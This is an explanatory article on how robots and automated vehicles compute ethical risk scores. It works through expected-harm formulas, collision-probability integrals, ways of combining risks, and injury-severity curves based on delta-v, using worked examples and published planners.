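# Quantitative ethical risk assessment for robot action selection

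## What does it mean to give a robot's action an ethical risk score?

An ethical risk score is a number that expresses the risk of morally relevant harm from an action a robot could take. The robot's software computes the score before the robot moves, compares it with the scores of the alternatives, and uses the comparison to help choose an action. Most of the worked-out systems are for automated vehicles, where the action is a path through traffic and the harm is injury in a crash, but researchers have also proposed scores for household robots and robot arms. The arithmetic comes from risk analysis, which multiplies the size of a harm by its likelihood. For example, a reactor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people has an expected loss of one life. The disputes are mostly about moral philosophy, because someone has to decide which harms the score should include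 and which people's harms should count.

### The loop and its numbers

A robot that uses such a score repeatedly describes its present situation, generates possible actions, predicts what each would lead to, and evaluates the predicted situations. In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, Gips (1991) listed these four abilities as what a robot would need to judge actions by their consequences. Gips placed the ethics in the evaluation and acknowledged that prediction is extremely hard to program. Roboticists call the description of the situation the *state*, which for a vehicle holds the positions and speeds of everything nearby. An *action* is anything the robot could do from that state. For a vehicle, it is usually a *candidate trajectory*, one of the possible future motions that the planner chooses among.

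Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built this loop for a car. Their planner samples many trajectories from the car's current state and gives each one a risk value for every road user. It sorts the trajectories into four validity levels, partly by whether the risk stays under a fixed ceiling. Within the best level that has anything in it, the planner computes a cost for each trajectory, normally from risk, travel time and comfort together, and selects the cheapest. The car drives one time step of that trajectory and the planner starts over. (The prediction can also come from a simulation running inside the robot, as in the "consequence engine" of Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014).)

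The evaluation needs two kinds of number. *Harm* is damage to a person that counts morally, and *severity* is the number for how bad a harmful outcome is if it happens, often on a scale from 0, where nobody gets hurt, to 1, the worst the scale allows for. *Probability* is the chance of that outcome if the robot takes the action. Multiply the two for each outcome, add up the products, and the result is the action's *expected harm*:

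$$H(a) = \sum_x P(x \mid a)\, s(x)$$

Here *a* is the action, *x* runs over its possible outcomes, and *s* is severity. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) gives a formula of this form for cars. It describes the probabilities as among the most technically complex parts of the formula and severity as "the most morally difficult component".

In this example, a delivery robot is on a pavement, and a pedestrian looking at a phone is walking towards it. The robot's planner has two candidate trajectories. The near pass stays on the pavement and goes close by the pedestrian. The wide pass moves into the cycle lane, which gives the pedestrian plenty of room but creates some risk to a cyclist coming up behind. The numbers used for this example are invented.

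| Trajectory | Possible outcome | Probability | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near pass | Robot bumps the pedestrian, who gets a bruise | 4% | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| Near pass | Robot knocks the pedestrian down | 0.1% | 0.4 | 0.0004 |
| Wide pass | Robot bumps the pedestrian, who gets a bruise | 0.5% | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Wide pass | Cyclist swerves and falls | 0.2% | 0.5 | 0.0010 |

The near pass comes to 0.0012 and the wide pass to 0.0011, so a robot that minimises expected harm takes the cycle lane. If the designers score a bruise at 0.01 instead of 0.02, the near pass drops to 0.0008 and the wide pass only to 0.00105, so the robot stays on the pavement. Its choice changes because the designers revised their opinion of how bad a bruise is, even though nothing about the street has changed.

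The probabilities can also change which route the robot chooses. They are well *calibrated* if they match observed frequencies, so that a cyclist falls in about two of every thousand wide passes to which the software gives a 0.2% chance of a fall. If cyclists actually fall in four of every thousand, the wide pass has an expected harm of 0.0021, and the robot has been taking the worse route.

### Scoring at run time, reviewing at design time

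The robot does all of this at run time. "Ethical risk assessment" also refers to a review that a design team carries out before the product ships. The British Standards Institution (BSI) publishes guidance for such reviews as BS 8611. The case studies below take their definitions from the 2016 edition, *Robots and robotic devices*, which was in force until March 2023. It defines an *ethical harm* as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being, an *ethical hazard* as a potential source of such harm, and an *ethical risk* as the probability of the harm, given the frequency and severity of people's exposure to the hazard. BSI (2023) explains that, in the current edition, ethical hazards include physical, psychological and social hazards, while separate standards cover safety.

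Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, tried the method on an imaginary robot teddy bear. RoboTed recognises its owner's face, tells stories, sings, crawls about the floor and has a child-minder mode that lets parents listen, watch and speak remotely. The review covers physical, psychological, privacy and environmental hazards, rates each one High, Medium or Low, and proposes a remedy. Someone might trip over the crawling bear (Medium), so it should make a noise as it crawls. The child might come to believe that the bear has feelings for her (Medium), so the designers should keep talk of feelings out of its chatbot. Parents might come to rely on the child-minder mode (High), so the designers should remove it.

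The letters in this exercise officially rate how likely each risk is, but the argument for deleting the child-minder mode also rests on the consequences. Likelihood and consequences are not multiplied to produce a score. Winfield and Winkle acknowledge that the process is subjective and may miss hazards, and that no agreed measure exists for things like over-trust. They therefore want design teams to bring in potential users and psychologists.

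*Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) repeats the exercise on a real toy, a plush animal called Purrble that calms down when a child strokes it. Purrble's software keeps a running count that sets how fast its "heartbeat" vibrates, adding one point for a stroke on the back and subtracting twenty when the toy is upside down. These points don't measure risk to anyone. The toy plays no part in the ethical assessment, which produced recommendations such as thicker fur over the hard battery pack and a cover that parents can remove and wash.

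Later methods divide the work in the same way. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts structured group techniques from safety engineering to look for the ethical hazards of an assistive robot, from harm to one person to the loss of human dignity and cultural diversity. The findings of such a review can be used in a run-time score. If the delivery company's team noticed that the robot frightens people with poor eyesight, it could add fright to the list of outcomes, though someone would still have to work out a number for its severity.

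### Three families of score

Expected harm, as in the delivery example, is one possible run-time score. Geisslinger and colleagues compute a version of it for each road user, multiplying the probability of a collision by the estimated harm at each moment of the trajectory. They use the largest value rather than the sum because the chances of hitting the same person now and half a second later are not independent.

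A *risk field* is a function that assigns a risk value to every point in space, or to every state the robot could be in. If risk is pictured as height, each pedestrian stands on a hill and the planner searches for a route over low ground. The method is convenient because nobody has to list the possible outcomes one by one, but the risk values need not be probabilities.

Methods in the last family learn their scores from moral judgments. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) presents one for robot manipulation. An ethical governor is a supervisory layer that lets a proposed action through or replaces it with a safe one. Here, a language classifier reads a description of the task and outputs a probability for each of its labels. The score is 0.6 times the probability of the label "unsafe", plus two smaller terms, each weighted 0.2, for how unsure the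 classifier is and how its probabilities are spread. The paper calls this an "ethical risk field", though it assigns values to sentences, not points in space. A value of 0.3 for "unsafe" is the probability the classifier gives that label, not an estimate that three in ten such tasks would injure someone.

### What "ethical" adds to "safety"

A safety score can ignore the risk to everyone except the robot itself. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) point out that most risk-based planners either estimate risk only from the perspective of the *ego vehicle*, the automated vehicle doing the planning, or assume that risk is the same for everyone involved. Risk often differs between road users. A cyclist suffers far more in a collision than the people in the car do, and a driver who has the ego vehicle in a blind spot faces an uncertainty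 that the ego vehicle does not share. They define driving ethics as considering the costs and benefits of the vehicle's actions for all road users.

Gips had expressed the underlying choice as a set of weights. Each person's weight is multiplied by how well the action turns out for that person, and the results are added up. An egoist gives themselves a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. An altruist gives themselves 0 and others a positive weight. A classical utilitarian weights everyone equally, and someone concerned with justice might give more weight to people who are already badly off.

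Tolksdorf and colleagues ran a similar comparison in simulation, testing egoistic, altruistic and collective planner settings in 683 traffic scenarios. The collective cost was the average of the other two. At one T-junction, the egoistic vehicle turned left before another car arrived, while under the altruistic and collective settings it stopped and let the car pass. Over all scenarios, the collective setting cut the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoistic setting, and raised the ego vehicle's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic setting did worst on overall risk because it shifted so much risk to the ego vehicle. These percentages deserve some caution because the other simulated vehicles did not react to the ego vehicle, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other road users were about its plans.

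In a risk field, whose harm counts depends on who is assigned a hill of risk and how high that hill is. With a learned score, it depends on the people who judged the training examples and on what the task description mentions.

Counting everyone's risk doesn't settle how to divide it. In the delivery example, the wide pass has the lower total risk, but it shifts most of the pedestrian's risk to a cyclist who had no part in the encounter. A total doesn't show how risk is distributed, so Geisslinger and colleagues add terms to their cost function that penalise unequal risks and the worst possible harm to any one person. A field with one value per point has the same limitation as a total, unless its designers keep a separate layer for each person. A classifier could in principle respond to unfairness if its input text describes who bears the risk.

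Some harms cause no physical injury. Geisslinger and colleagues count only bodily harm, leaving out property damage, and they deliberately ignore age and gender. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) covers more kinds of harm. It represents each action as a set of branches, each with its events and their probabilities. Alongside the utilities, it keeps a list of forbidden states, such as someone having been deceived or a law having been broken, so an action that hurts nobody can still count as wrong. Kolker and colleagues also doubt, following the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, that a single number can capture how good or bad an outcome is. Learned scores can cover the widest range of harms, since people can condemn a lie as easily as a blow. But the psychological and social harms in BS 8611 are still mostly assessed in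 the design review, where ratings of High, Medium and Low are enough.

### From the Utilibot to risk management

*The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) describes one of the earlier designs for a robot of this kind, though it had no working machine. The Utilibot was to be a household robot that always took the action with the highest expected utility for human health. Utilities ranged from −1000 for death to +1000 for ideal vital signs. A body temperature of 108°F would score −1000, and 104°F perhaps −800. One probabilistic network would track the person's health through a wearable monitor, and a second would track hazards in the home, such as the chance of a fall on a wet floor. A third would combine both with the robot's possible actions and their utilities, and a planner would then work out the best course of action. For example, before mopping the kitchen, the robot might ask whether anyone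 planned to walk through in the next twenty minutes.

Cloos argued that vital signs keep the scale from being arbitrary, because the healthy range is a fact about the species. This argument works better for the ends of the scale than for the middle, since no fact about the species determines that a high fever should score −800. The first version would monitor only one person. Version 3.0 introduced a second, so earlier versions did not have to address how to divide risk between people.

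Goodall argued in 2014 that even a perfectly functioning automated vehicle will sometimes crash, and that programmers decide in advance how it does so. In his example, a bus veers into the vehicle's lane on a bridge. The vehicle can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past and hope that the bus corrects its course. Choosing between these requires some measure of severity, and the obvious measures lead to perverse choices. A vehicle that minimises repair costs will hit the cheaper of two cars. One that minimises injury will hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, which penalises people who bought protection.

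Discussion of such cases tended to follow the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In 2016 Goodall argued that this was the wrong main model for automated driving. He granted that dilemmas are good for probing intuitions and for testing a strategy at its limits. But they offer two options where a driver usually has many, they treat every outcome as certain, and hardly anyone has faced one on the road, which makes it easier for critics to dismiss the whole subject. A real vehicle might estimate a 90% chance that it has detected a pedestrian and a 70% chance that she will step out. How far to keep from her and where to drive in the lane are already ethical choices. Each choice carries a slight risk, and once it is fixed in software, any imbalance in risk between road users leads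 to actual crashes.

Goodall proposed treating these decisions as risk management. The vehicle multiplies the magnitude of each possible outcome by its likelihood, adds up the products for each option, and compares the totals. Investigators could trace the calculation after a crash, and the method always produces a recommendation, whereas a vehicle that follows fixed rules can get stuck when the rules conflict. Goodall also saw that the method could shift risk onto people who hadn't agreed to it. For example, a vehicle with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right would edge towards the small car to keep total harm low, since hitting the car would be less severe. Over millions of miles, this would shift risk from truck drivers to the drivers of small cars. He thought the public might eventually accept this if manufacturers disclosed how the software distributes risk and could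 give a coherent reason for it.

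## How does a robot estimate the chance that an action will hurt someone?

The delivery example used an invented 4% chance that the near pass would bump the pedestrian. A real planner has to calculate this chance, sometimes for thousands of candidate trajectories in each planning cycle. It first predicts where the person will be, as a probability distribution. Then it adds up the probability of every position where the robot and the person would touch, which gives the *probability of collision*. The planner combines this with severity to get the expected harm. The methods below are all for vehicles.

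### Predicting where people will be

No model can predict exactly where a person will walk or drive, because the same past can lead to several futures. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a neural network called Wale-Net that predicts a distribution over a vehicle's future positions. Its inputs are up to two seconds of the vehicle's past positions, the past positions of the road users around it, and an image of the road layout. For each tenth of a second into the future, it outputs an expected position and a covariance matrix, which gives the spread in each direction and the correlation between the two directions. These define a *bivariate normal distribution*, a bell-shaped surface over the road that is highest at the expected position. Training penalises the network for assigning low probability density to the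 vehicle's actual position, which happens when the distribution is narrow and in the wrong place, or so wide that its density is low everywhere.

The width strongly affects the later steps, and it can be wrong. Tolksdorf and colleagues used Wale-Net in their 2026 simulations and found that it often gave physically impossible, overconfident predictions, particularly for the first moments. Whenever a prediction broke an acceleration limit, they replaced it with one from a simple model in which the vehicle keeps its speed and turn rate and the uncertainty grows steadily with time.

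A single bell curve is also a poor model of where a pedestrian at the kerb will be next, since she will either wait or cross. The curve may peak between those two positions, where she is unlikely to be.

### Integrating over the positions where bodies overlap

Tolksdorf, Birkner and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Collision Probability Estimation for Automated Driving using Multi-circular Shape Approximations*, give a general definition of the collision probability. A vehicle's *configuration* is its position and heading, and its *footprint* is the patch of ground it covers in that configuration. The collision set contains every configuration of the other vehicle in which its footprint overlaps the ego vehicle's:

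$$\mathcal{A} = \{\,y : S_e \cap S_o(y) \neq \emptyset\,\}, \qquad P_{\text{coll}} = \int_{\mathcal{A}} p(y)\,dy$$

Here *y* is a configuration of the other vehicle, *S<sub>e</sub>* and *S<sub>o</sub>(y)* are the two footprints, and *p* is the predicted probability density.

The integral is easy for two parallel cars. Suppose each is 2 m wide and 5 m long, and their headings are known exactly. They overlap if their centres are less than 2 m apart sideways and less than 5 m apart lengthwise. The collision set is therefore a rectangle, 4 m wide and 10 m long, centred on the ego vehicle's centre.

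Suppose the other car's expected position is level with the ego vehicle and 2.5 m to the side, with a standard deviation of 1 m in each direction. If the prediction is exactly right, the cars miss each other by half a metre. There is a 31% chance that the real sideways distance is under 2 m, and the lengthwise condition is almost certain to hold, so the collision probability is 31%.

If the expected position instead coincides with the ego vehicle's, but the standard deviation is 10 m, the chance of being within 2 m sideways is 16% and within 5 m lengthwise is 38%, which multiply to about 6%. A very uncertain prediction of a direct hit can therefore mean less danger than a more certain prediction of a near miss.

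Uncertain headings make the problem harder, because the corners of a turning car sweep out extra ground. *MoCCA* (Kern and Birkner, 2026) explains that the calculation for two rectangular vehicles then requires a three-dimensional integral, which takes a lot of computing. The general alternative is Monte Carlo sampling, in which the computer draws thousands of random configurations from the predicted distribution and calculates the share in which the vehicles overlap.

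Sampling is slow. In a 2024 comparison by Tolksdorf and colleagues, 10,000 samples took 56 milliseconds on a notebook computer, while their formula solved the same problem in 0.17 milliseconds. At 56 milliseconds each, checking 1,000 trajectories at a single moment would take almost a minute. Sampling can also underestimate the risk. If the true probability of a collision is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 samples contain no collision, and the planner would then treat the risk as zero.

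The faster formulas replace the vehicles with circles. A circle is the same shape at every heading, so the calculation can ignore heading. The 2024 method covers the ego vehicle with a row of overlapping circles and the other vehicle with a single circle. Two integrals remain, and one has a known solution, so the computer only has to evaluate the other. Some positions of the other vehicle touch two neighbouring circles and would be counted twice, so the method subtracts their probability once.

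Circles that cover a whole car also cover some of the ground beside it, which makes the estimated collision probability too high. For a car 5 m long and 2.2 m wide, Kern and Birkner calculate that a single circle sticks out 1.63 m on each side, while a row of several circles sticks out only 0.28 m. In their test of two such cars passing with 1.1 m between them, the single-circle method gave a collision probability of 100%.

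Kern and Birkner's own method uses one smaller circle per vehicle and slides it along the vehicle's centreline to the point where the two vehicles are closest. This is nearly as fast as using one large circle, but the smaller circles leave parts of each vehicle uncovered, so the method can miss collisions. In the passing test, with a standard deviation of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) in the other car's heading, they give an upper bound of 49.6% for this error.

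They show that a safety margin around the circles can reduce the bound to 0.3%. The size of the margin depends on how accurately the ego vehicle estimates the other car's heading. For these cars, their formula gives a margin of about 15 cm if the heading's standard deviation is 0.1 radians, but about 41 m if it is 0.5 radians, so the margin is practical only when the heading is fairly certain.

Geisslinger's planner uses another approximation, integrating the predicted density over the ego vehicle's own rectangle. It accounts for the other vehicle's length by adding distributions at that vehicle's front and rear, but it ignores the width. In the example with the 2.5 m offset, the distribution at the other car's centre gives about 7%, while the true figure is 31%. The front and rear distributions lie on the same line, so they can't make up the difference.

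### Putting severity inside the integral

The harm done by a collision depends on how fast the vehicles are going and which parts of them hit. If a planner calculates the collision probability first and multiplies it by a single severity afterwards, it loses this information. Tolksdorf and colleagues (2026) therefore put severity inside the integral. With the notation slightly simplified, the risk from one other vehicle at one moment is:

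$$R=\int_0^{2\pi}\!\int_0^{\bar\rho} p(\phi,\rho)\left[\sum_{m}\int_{I_m(\phi,\rho)} p(\theta)\,\bar s_m(\theta)\,d\theta\right]d\rho\,d\phi$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

- The angle *θ* is the difference between the two vehicles' headings, and *s̄<sub>m</sub>(θ)* is the expected severity of a collision at that angle, averaged over the speeds the other vehicle might have.
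- The intervals *I<sub>m</sub>* contain the values of *θ* at which the vehicles overlap, given that the other vehicle is at distance *ρ* in direction *φ*. The inner integral weights each severity by the probability of its angle.
- The outer integrals repeat this for every direction and for every distance up to *ρ̄*, beyond which the vehicles can't touch.

Circles again represent the vehicles, and each pair of circles can have its own severity function. For example, contact between the ego vehicle's front circle and the other vehicle's rear circle corresponds to a rear-end collision. If several pairs touch at once, the algorithm averages their severities. If every collision has a severity of 1, the expression reduces to the collision probability.

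The formula multiplies separate densities for position and heading, and averages over speed separately. This is correct only if the three are independent, which Tolksdorf and colleagues assume. In real traffic they are often linked. A car that brakes harder than expected is both slower and further back, and a cyclist who swerves changes heading and position together. The integral then gives too little weight to the combinations that usually occur, because it gives some to combinations that hardly ever do.

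### The EthicAR shortcut

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses a much simpler formula. Its system, EthicAR, learns to drive in simulation and treats risk to road users as a cost. For each moment, EthicAR first sets *P*<sub>sat</sub> to 1 if the ego vehicle's bounding box would overlap the other road user's box were that road user exactly at the expected position, and to 0 otherwise.

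If the boxes overlap, EthicAR computes the *Mahalanobis distance* *D* between the ego vehicle's planned position and the other road user's expected position. This is a distance measured in standard deviations, so a metre counts for less in a direction where the prediction is vague. The collision probability is then:

$$D^2=(p_e-\mu_o)^\top\Sigma_o^{-1}(p_e-\mu_o), \qquad P = P_{\text{sat}}\left[1-F_{\chi^2}(D^2;2)\right]$$

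*p<sub>e</sub>* is the ego vehicle's planned position, and *μ<sub>o</sub>* and *Σ<sub>o</sub>* are the other road user's expected position and covariance matrix. *F* is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the expression in brackets equals *e*<sup>−*D*²/2</sup>.

The expression in brackets is the probability that the other road user ends up at least as far from its expected position, in standard deviations, as the ego vehicle's planned position is. This is not the probability of a collision, because it includes cases where the road user ends up on the opposite side, well away from the ego vehicle, and it doesn't account for the sizes of the vehicles. If the planned and expected positions coincide, *D* is 0 and the formula gives 1, however uncertain the prediction is.

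The earlier example of the parallel cars shows how far off the formula can be. The other car is level with the ego vehicle in every row, and the standard deviation is the same in both directions.

| Sideways offset | Standard deviation | EthicAR formula | True overlap probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.5 m | 100% | over 99.9% |
| 0 m | 10 m | 100% | 6% |
| 1.9 m | 1 m | 16% | 54% |
| 2.1 m | 1 m | 0% | 46% |
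| 2.5 m | 1 m | 0% | 31% |

When the positions coincide and the standard deviation is 10 m, the formula gives a risk of 100%, but the true risk is 6%. With an offset of 2.5 m and a standard deviation of 1 m, it gives zero when the true risk is 31%. Dropping the overlap check wouldn't fix this second error, since the expression in brackets comes to only 4% there. The true risk also falls only slightly between the rows for 1.9 m and 2.1 m, but the formula drops to zero as soon as the boxes at the expected positions stop overlapping. A planner that relied on it would assign zero risk to passing another car with a 10 cm gap.

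Li and Okhrin say that the method is accurate and takes less computation than sampling without losing reliability. The examples contradict the claim about accuracy. The formula might still be useful as a warning signal in training, because its value is high when two expected paths run into each other. But multiplying that value by an estimate of harm, as EthicAR does, doesn't give expected harm.

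### Merging risks over time and over several collisions

All of these calculations apply to a single moment, but the planner usually needs one number for the whole trajectory. A two-second trajectory with a check every tenth of a second has 20 moments. Suppose the probability of being in collision with a particular cyclist is 2% at each moment, and severity is constant. Planners commonly combine these values by taking the largest, adding them, or multiplying the probabilities of avoiding a collision at each moment and subtracting the product from one.

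| Rule | 20 checks, 0.1 s apart | 40 checks, 0.05 s apart | Exact if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 2% | 2% | every possible collision includes the riskiest moment |
| One minus the product of survivals | 33% | 55% | collisions at different moments are independent |
| Sum | 40% | 80% | no possible future has a collision at more than one moment |

Checking for collisions twice as often doesn't change the actual risk, but it doubles the sum of the probabilities from each check and raises the estimate that treats the checks as independent from 33% to 55%. Collisions a twentieth of a second apart are far from independent, so Geisslinger and colleagues use the highest probability from any single check.

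But the maximum can be too low. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a pedestrian steps out immediately and is hit after one second, and a 10% chance that she hesitates, steps out later and is hit after two seconds. Only one of these can happen, so the total chance of a collision is 20%, but the maximum is 10%. In general, the true probability is at least the maximum and at most the sum.

Geisslinger acknowledges that the maximum is an approximation, but explains that it is unavoidable with the neural network's predictions. The network outputs a separate distribution for each moment and does not represent how a deviation at one moment carries over to the next. If the model predicted entire paths, the planner could sample many of them and calculate the share that hit the ego vehicle at any point.

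Li and Okhrin also take the maximum, although they say they assume collisions at different time steps are independent, which would call for the product. Tolksdorf and colleagues (2026) add up the risks over time, using a discount function that can give later moments less weight. Their total is a penalty for comparing trajectories, and it can exceed 1. Shortening the time step would increase the total, so its weight against the planner's other goals would need adjusting.

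Planners also need a way to merge possible collisions with different road users. Geisslinger and colleagues use one minus the product for the ego vehicle's combined risk, which they compare with the fixed ceiling:

$$R = 1 - \prod_i (1 - R_i)$$

Risks of 0.1 and 0.2 combine to 0.28. This formula for probabilities makes sense here because the harm value is itself the probability of a serious injury. It assumes that the collisions are independent, so it neglects interactions between road users, as Geisslinger points out. For example, two cars in a queue are likely to brake at the same time.

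Tolksdorf and colleagues instead average the risk over all the other road users. If a lone cyclist's risk is 0.02 and a distant car with no risk comes into view, the average falls to 0.01. This halves the weight of the cyclist's risk against the goal of keeping to the planned route and speed, though it doesn't change which trajectory has the lowest risk.

### What the estimate usually leaves out

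Most of these methods include only some of the uncertainty. Geisslinger and colleagues count uncertainty about where other road users will go, but leave out errors in detecting and locating them and in controlling the vehicle. The 2024 method of Tolksdorf and colleagues assumes that the ego vehicle knows its own position and heading exactly. Li and Okhrin assume that perception is reliable. For pedestrians and cyclists, they also take future movements from recorded data and add random noise, but a vehicle on the street wouldn't have that data. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, there is no distribution to integrate, so she adds nothing to the score.

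Risk estimates usually also leave out people's reactions to the robot, as the 2026 simulations did. If a robot car cuts in front of a driver who would have braked, leaving out the braking makes the estimate too high. If the manoeuvre startles the driver into swerving, the estimate may be too low. Tolksdorf and colleagues also leave out collisions between other road users, so they don't count a crash in which a driver brakes for the robot car and is hit from behind.

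Geisslinger counts a collision only if the two shapes overlap at the moment of the check. A predicted position on the far side of the ego vehicle therefore counts as safe, even if the other car could only have got there by driving through the ego vehicle. The calculation covers only the next two seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 28 m. Geisslinger reports that longer horizons brought no significant improvement in preliminary experiments and took more computing time.

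Some injuries involve no contact with the robot. In the delivery example, most of the wide pass's expected harm came from the cyclist's fall, but a collision integral would give the fall a probability of zero because the cyclist never touches the robot. To include it, the delivery company would need a separate estimate of how often cyclists fall when a robot moves into their lane.

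## How is the severity of harm turned into a number?

The severities in the delivery example (0.02 for a bruise, 0.5 for a cyclist's fall) were invented. Engineers can fit severities for traffic injuries to crash records, because doctors and police already grade how badly people are hurt. Nobody keeps comparable records of patients whose refusals a robot ignored, so the scores proposed for such harms rest on expert opinion.

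### Grading injuries

The Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) gives each injury a grade from 1 (minor) to 6 (beyond treatment). A person's *MAIS*, or Maximum AIS, is the grade of their worst injury. *MAIS3+* means the worst injury is grade 3 (serious) or higher. A broken thigh bone is a typical grade 3 injury.

MAIS counts only the worst injury, and other scales would rank some crashes differently. One is the Injury Severity Score (ISS), which the US National Academies considered as a basis for injury prediction models. It takes the highest AIS grade in each of the three worst-injured body regions, squares the grades and adds them up, giving a score from 1 to 75. Suppose one cyclist has a grade 3 leg injury, a grade 3 chest injury and a grade 2 head injury, while another has a single grade 4 head injury. The second cyclist is worse off under MAIS, by 4 to 3, but the first is worse off under the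 ISS, by 22 to 16.

Another candidate, the FCI, rates how well a person functions over the twelve months after the crash, on a scale from 0 to 100. It can capture a lasting disability from an injury that was never life-threatening. The project used an edition of the AIS that had no direct conversion to FCI values.

### From a collision to a chance of serious injury

A planner has to estimate the injury before the crash, from things it can measure. Crash researchers estimate injury with an *injury risk curve*, which the National Academies describe as a mathematical expression that converts a measured value into a probability of injury. In crash tests, the measured value usually comes from a dummy and applies to one part of the body. A planner has no dummy measurements, so it uses *delta-v* (Δv), the change in a vehicle's or person's speed during the collision. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed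 Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) describes delta-v as the best available measure of crash severity for anyone without sophisticated crash-test equipment.

The planner can calculate delta-v in advance from the conservation of momentum. Suppose that two road users, A and B, collide and move on together. Their shared velocity afterwards is the average of their velocities before, weighted by mass. A's change of velocity is therefore the difference between the two original velocities, multiplied by B's share of the total mass. Geisslinger and colleagues use this result, which can be written in two parts:

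$$v_{\text{rel}} = \sqrt{v_A^2-2v_Av_B\cos\alpha+v_B^2}, \qquad \Delta v_A = v_{\text{rel}}\cdot\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed and *α* is the angle between the two directions of travel. The relative speed *v*<sub>rel</sub> is one road user's speed as seen from the other. It equals the sum of the two speeds in a head-on collision and the difference between them in a rear-end collision.

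Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) collides at a right angle with a cyclist who is travelling at 5 m/s and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. Their relative speed is √(100 + 25), or about 11.2 m/s. Because the car has 94% of the total mass, the cyclist's velocity changes by 94% of the relative speed, about 10.5 m/s, while the car's changes by only 0.6 m/s. The table gives the same calculation for other road users crossing at 5 m/s.

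| Other road user | Delta-v of the car | Delta-v of the other road user |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist, 90 kg | 0.6 m/s | 10.5 m/s |
| Car, 1,500 kg | 5.6 m/s | 5.6 m/s |
| Truck, 15,000 kg | 10.2 m/s | 1.0 m/s |

A second equation converts delta-v into harm:

$$H = P_{\text{MAIS3+}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

This is a logistic curve, an S-shape that rises from near 0 to near 1. The coefficient *c*<sub>0</sub> sets how far to the right the rise begins, *c*<sub>1</sub> sets how steep it is, and *c*<sub>area</sub> shifts the curve according to which part of the vehicle is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the coefficients from the Crash Report Sampling System, a US government database of police-reported crashes. They estimated one set for protected road users, such as people in cars and trucks, and another for unprotected ones, such as pedestrians and cyclists.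 At the same delta-v, the unprotected curve gives the higher harm.

Geisslinger leaves the details of the regression to a separate work, but the planner's code is public in TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*. The following example uses invented coefficients to show the last steps of the calculation. For the cyclist, *c*<sub>0</sub> is 5 and *c*<sub>1</sub> is 0.4 per m/s. For the car's occupants, *c*<sub>0</sub> is 6 and *c*<sub>1</sub> is 0.25 per m/s, with no shift for the impact area. The cyclist's harm is then 0.31 and the occupants' harm is 0.003. If the planner estimates a 10% chance of this collision, the cyclist's risk is 0.031 and the occupants' risk is 0.0003. Braking to 7 m/s before the impact would cut the cyclist's harm to 0.15.

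The occupants' value is almost entirely an artefact of the logistic curve, which never reaches zero. With these coefficients, it gives a harm of 0.0025 even at a delta-v of 0, where nobody can be hurt. Geisslinger acknowledges that the curve is inaccurate there but doesn't expect this to matter, on the grounds that a delta-v of 0 means both objects are standing still and don't collide. In the crossing example, however, both road users are moving, and the car's delta-v is close to zero only because the cyclist is so light. The same happens whenever a car hits a pedestrian or a cyclist, and these are the cases where a sound comparison between the people inside the car and the person outside it matters most for the planner.

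### What the harm value leaves out

Defining harm as the probability of MAIS3+ makes the number testable. A harm of 0.31 means that about 31 of every 100 such collisions should leave the cyclist seriously injured. (The curves were fitted to human drivers' crashes and may not hold for automated fleets.) The definition also lets Geisslinger and colleagues avoid judging whether death or a life-long disability is worse, which they explicitly decline to do.

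But in practice the planner gives a collision that is 30% likely to break a thigh bone the same score as one that is 30% likely to kill. A grade 2 injury adds nothing to the score, however likely it is. The highest score means that serious injury is certain, though death may not be.

A designer could compute a finer score from the momentum study, which plots a separate curve for each threshold from MAIS1+ to MAIS5+ and another for death. Subtracting each curve from the curve for the next lower threshold gives the probability of each exact grade. The designer could multiply these probabilities by weights and add them up, but would have to choose the weights, including how much a death counts relative to a severe injury.

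The model leaves out age and sex, which Geisslinger regards as discriminatory factors. It therefore assigns a frail 85-year-old pedestrian the same harm value as an average pedestrian, and the planner underestimates the danger to her. If the model included age, the car would give more room to people who look old and therefore less to people who look young. Geisslinger and colleagues think ethics committees have already ruled this out.

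Other factors are left out because a car can't observe them. It can't see how many people are in another vehicle, where they are sitting or which safety equipment they have. Occupancy also affects the crash records. When Geisslinger fitted separate coefficients for different impact areas, a hit on the driver's side came out worse than the same hit on the passenger's side. Cars always have a driver but often have no front passenger, so someone is more likely to be injured in a crash on the driver's side. With these coefficients, the planner would have treated the passenger's side as safer to hit, so Geisslinger made the impact areas symmetrical.

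For pedestrians and cyclists, the kind of vehicle that hits them hardly changes the formula's result. If the car in the crossing example weighed 2,500 kg instead of 1,500 kg, the cyclist's delta-v would rise by only 2%. The formula also leaves out the shape of the vehicle's front, so a planner using it would give nearly the same harm value for a pedestrian hit by a low saloon as for one hit by a tall pickup truck at the same speed. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) models the combined effect of impact speed and front-end height.

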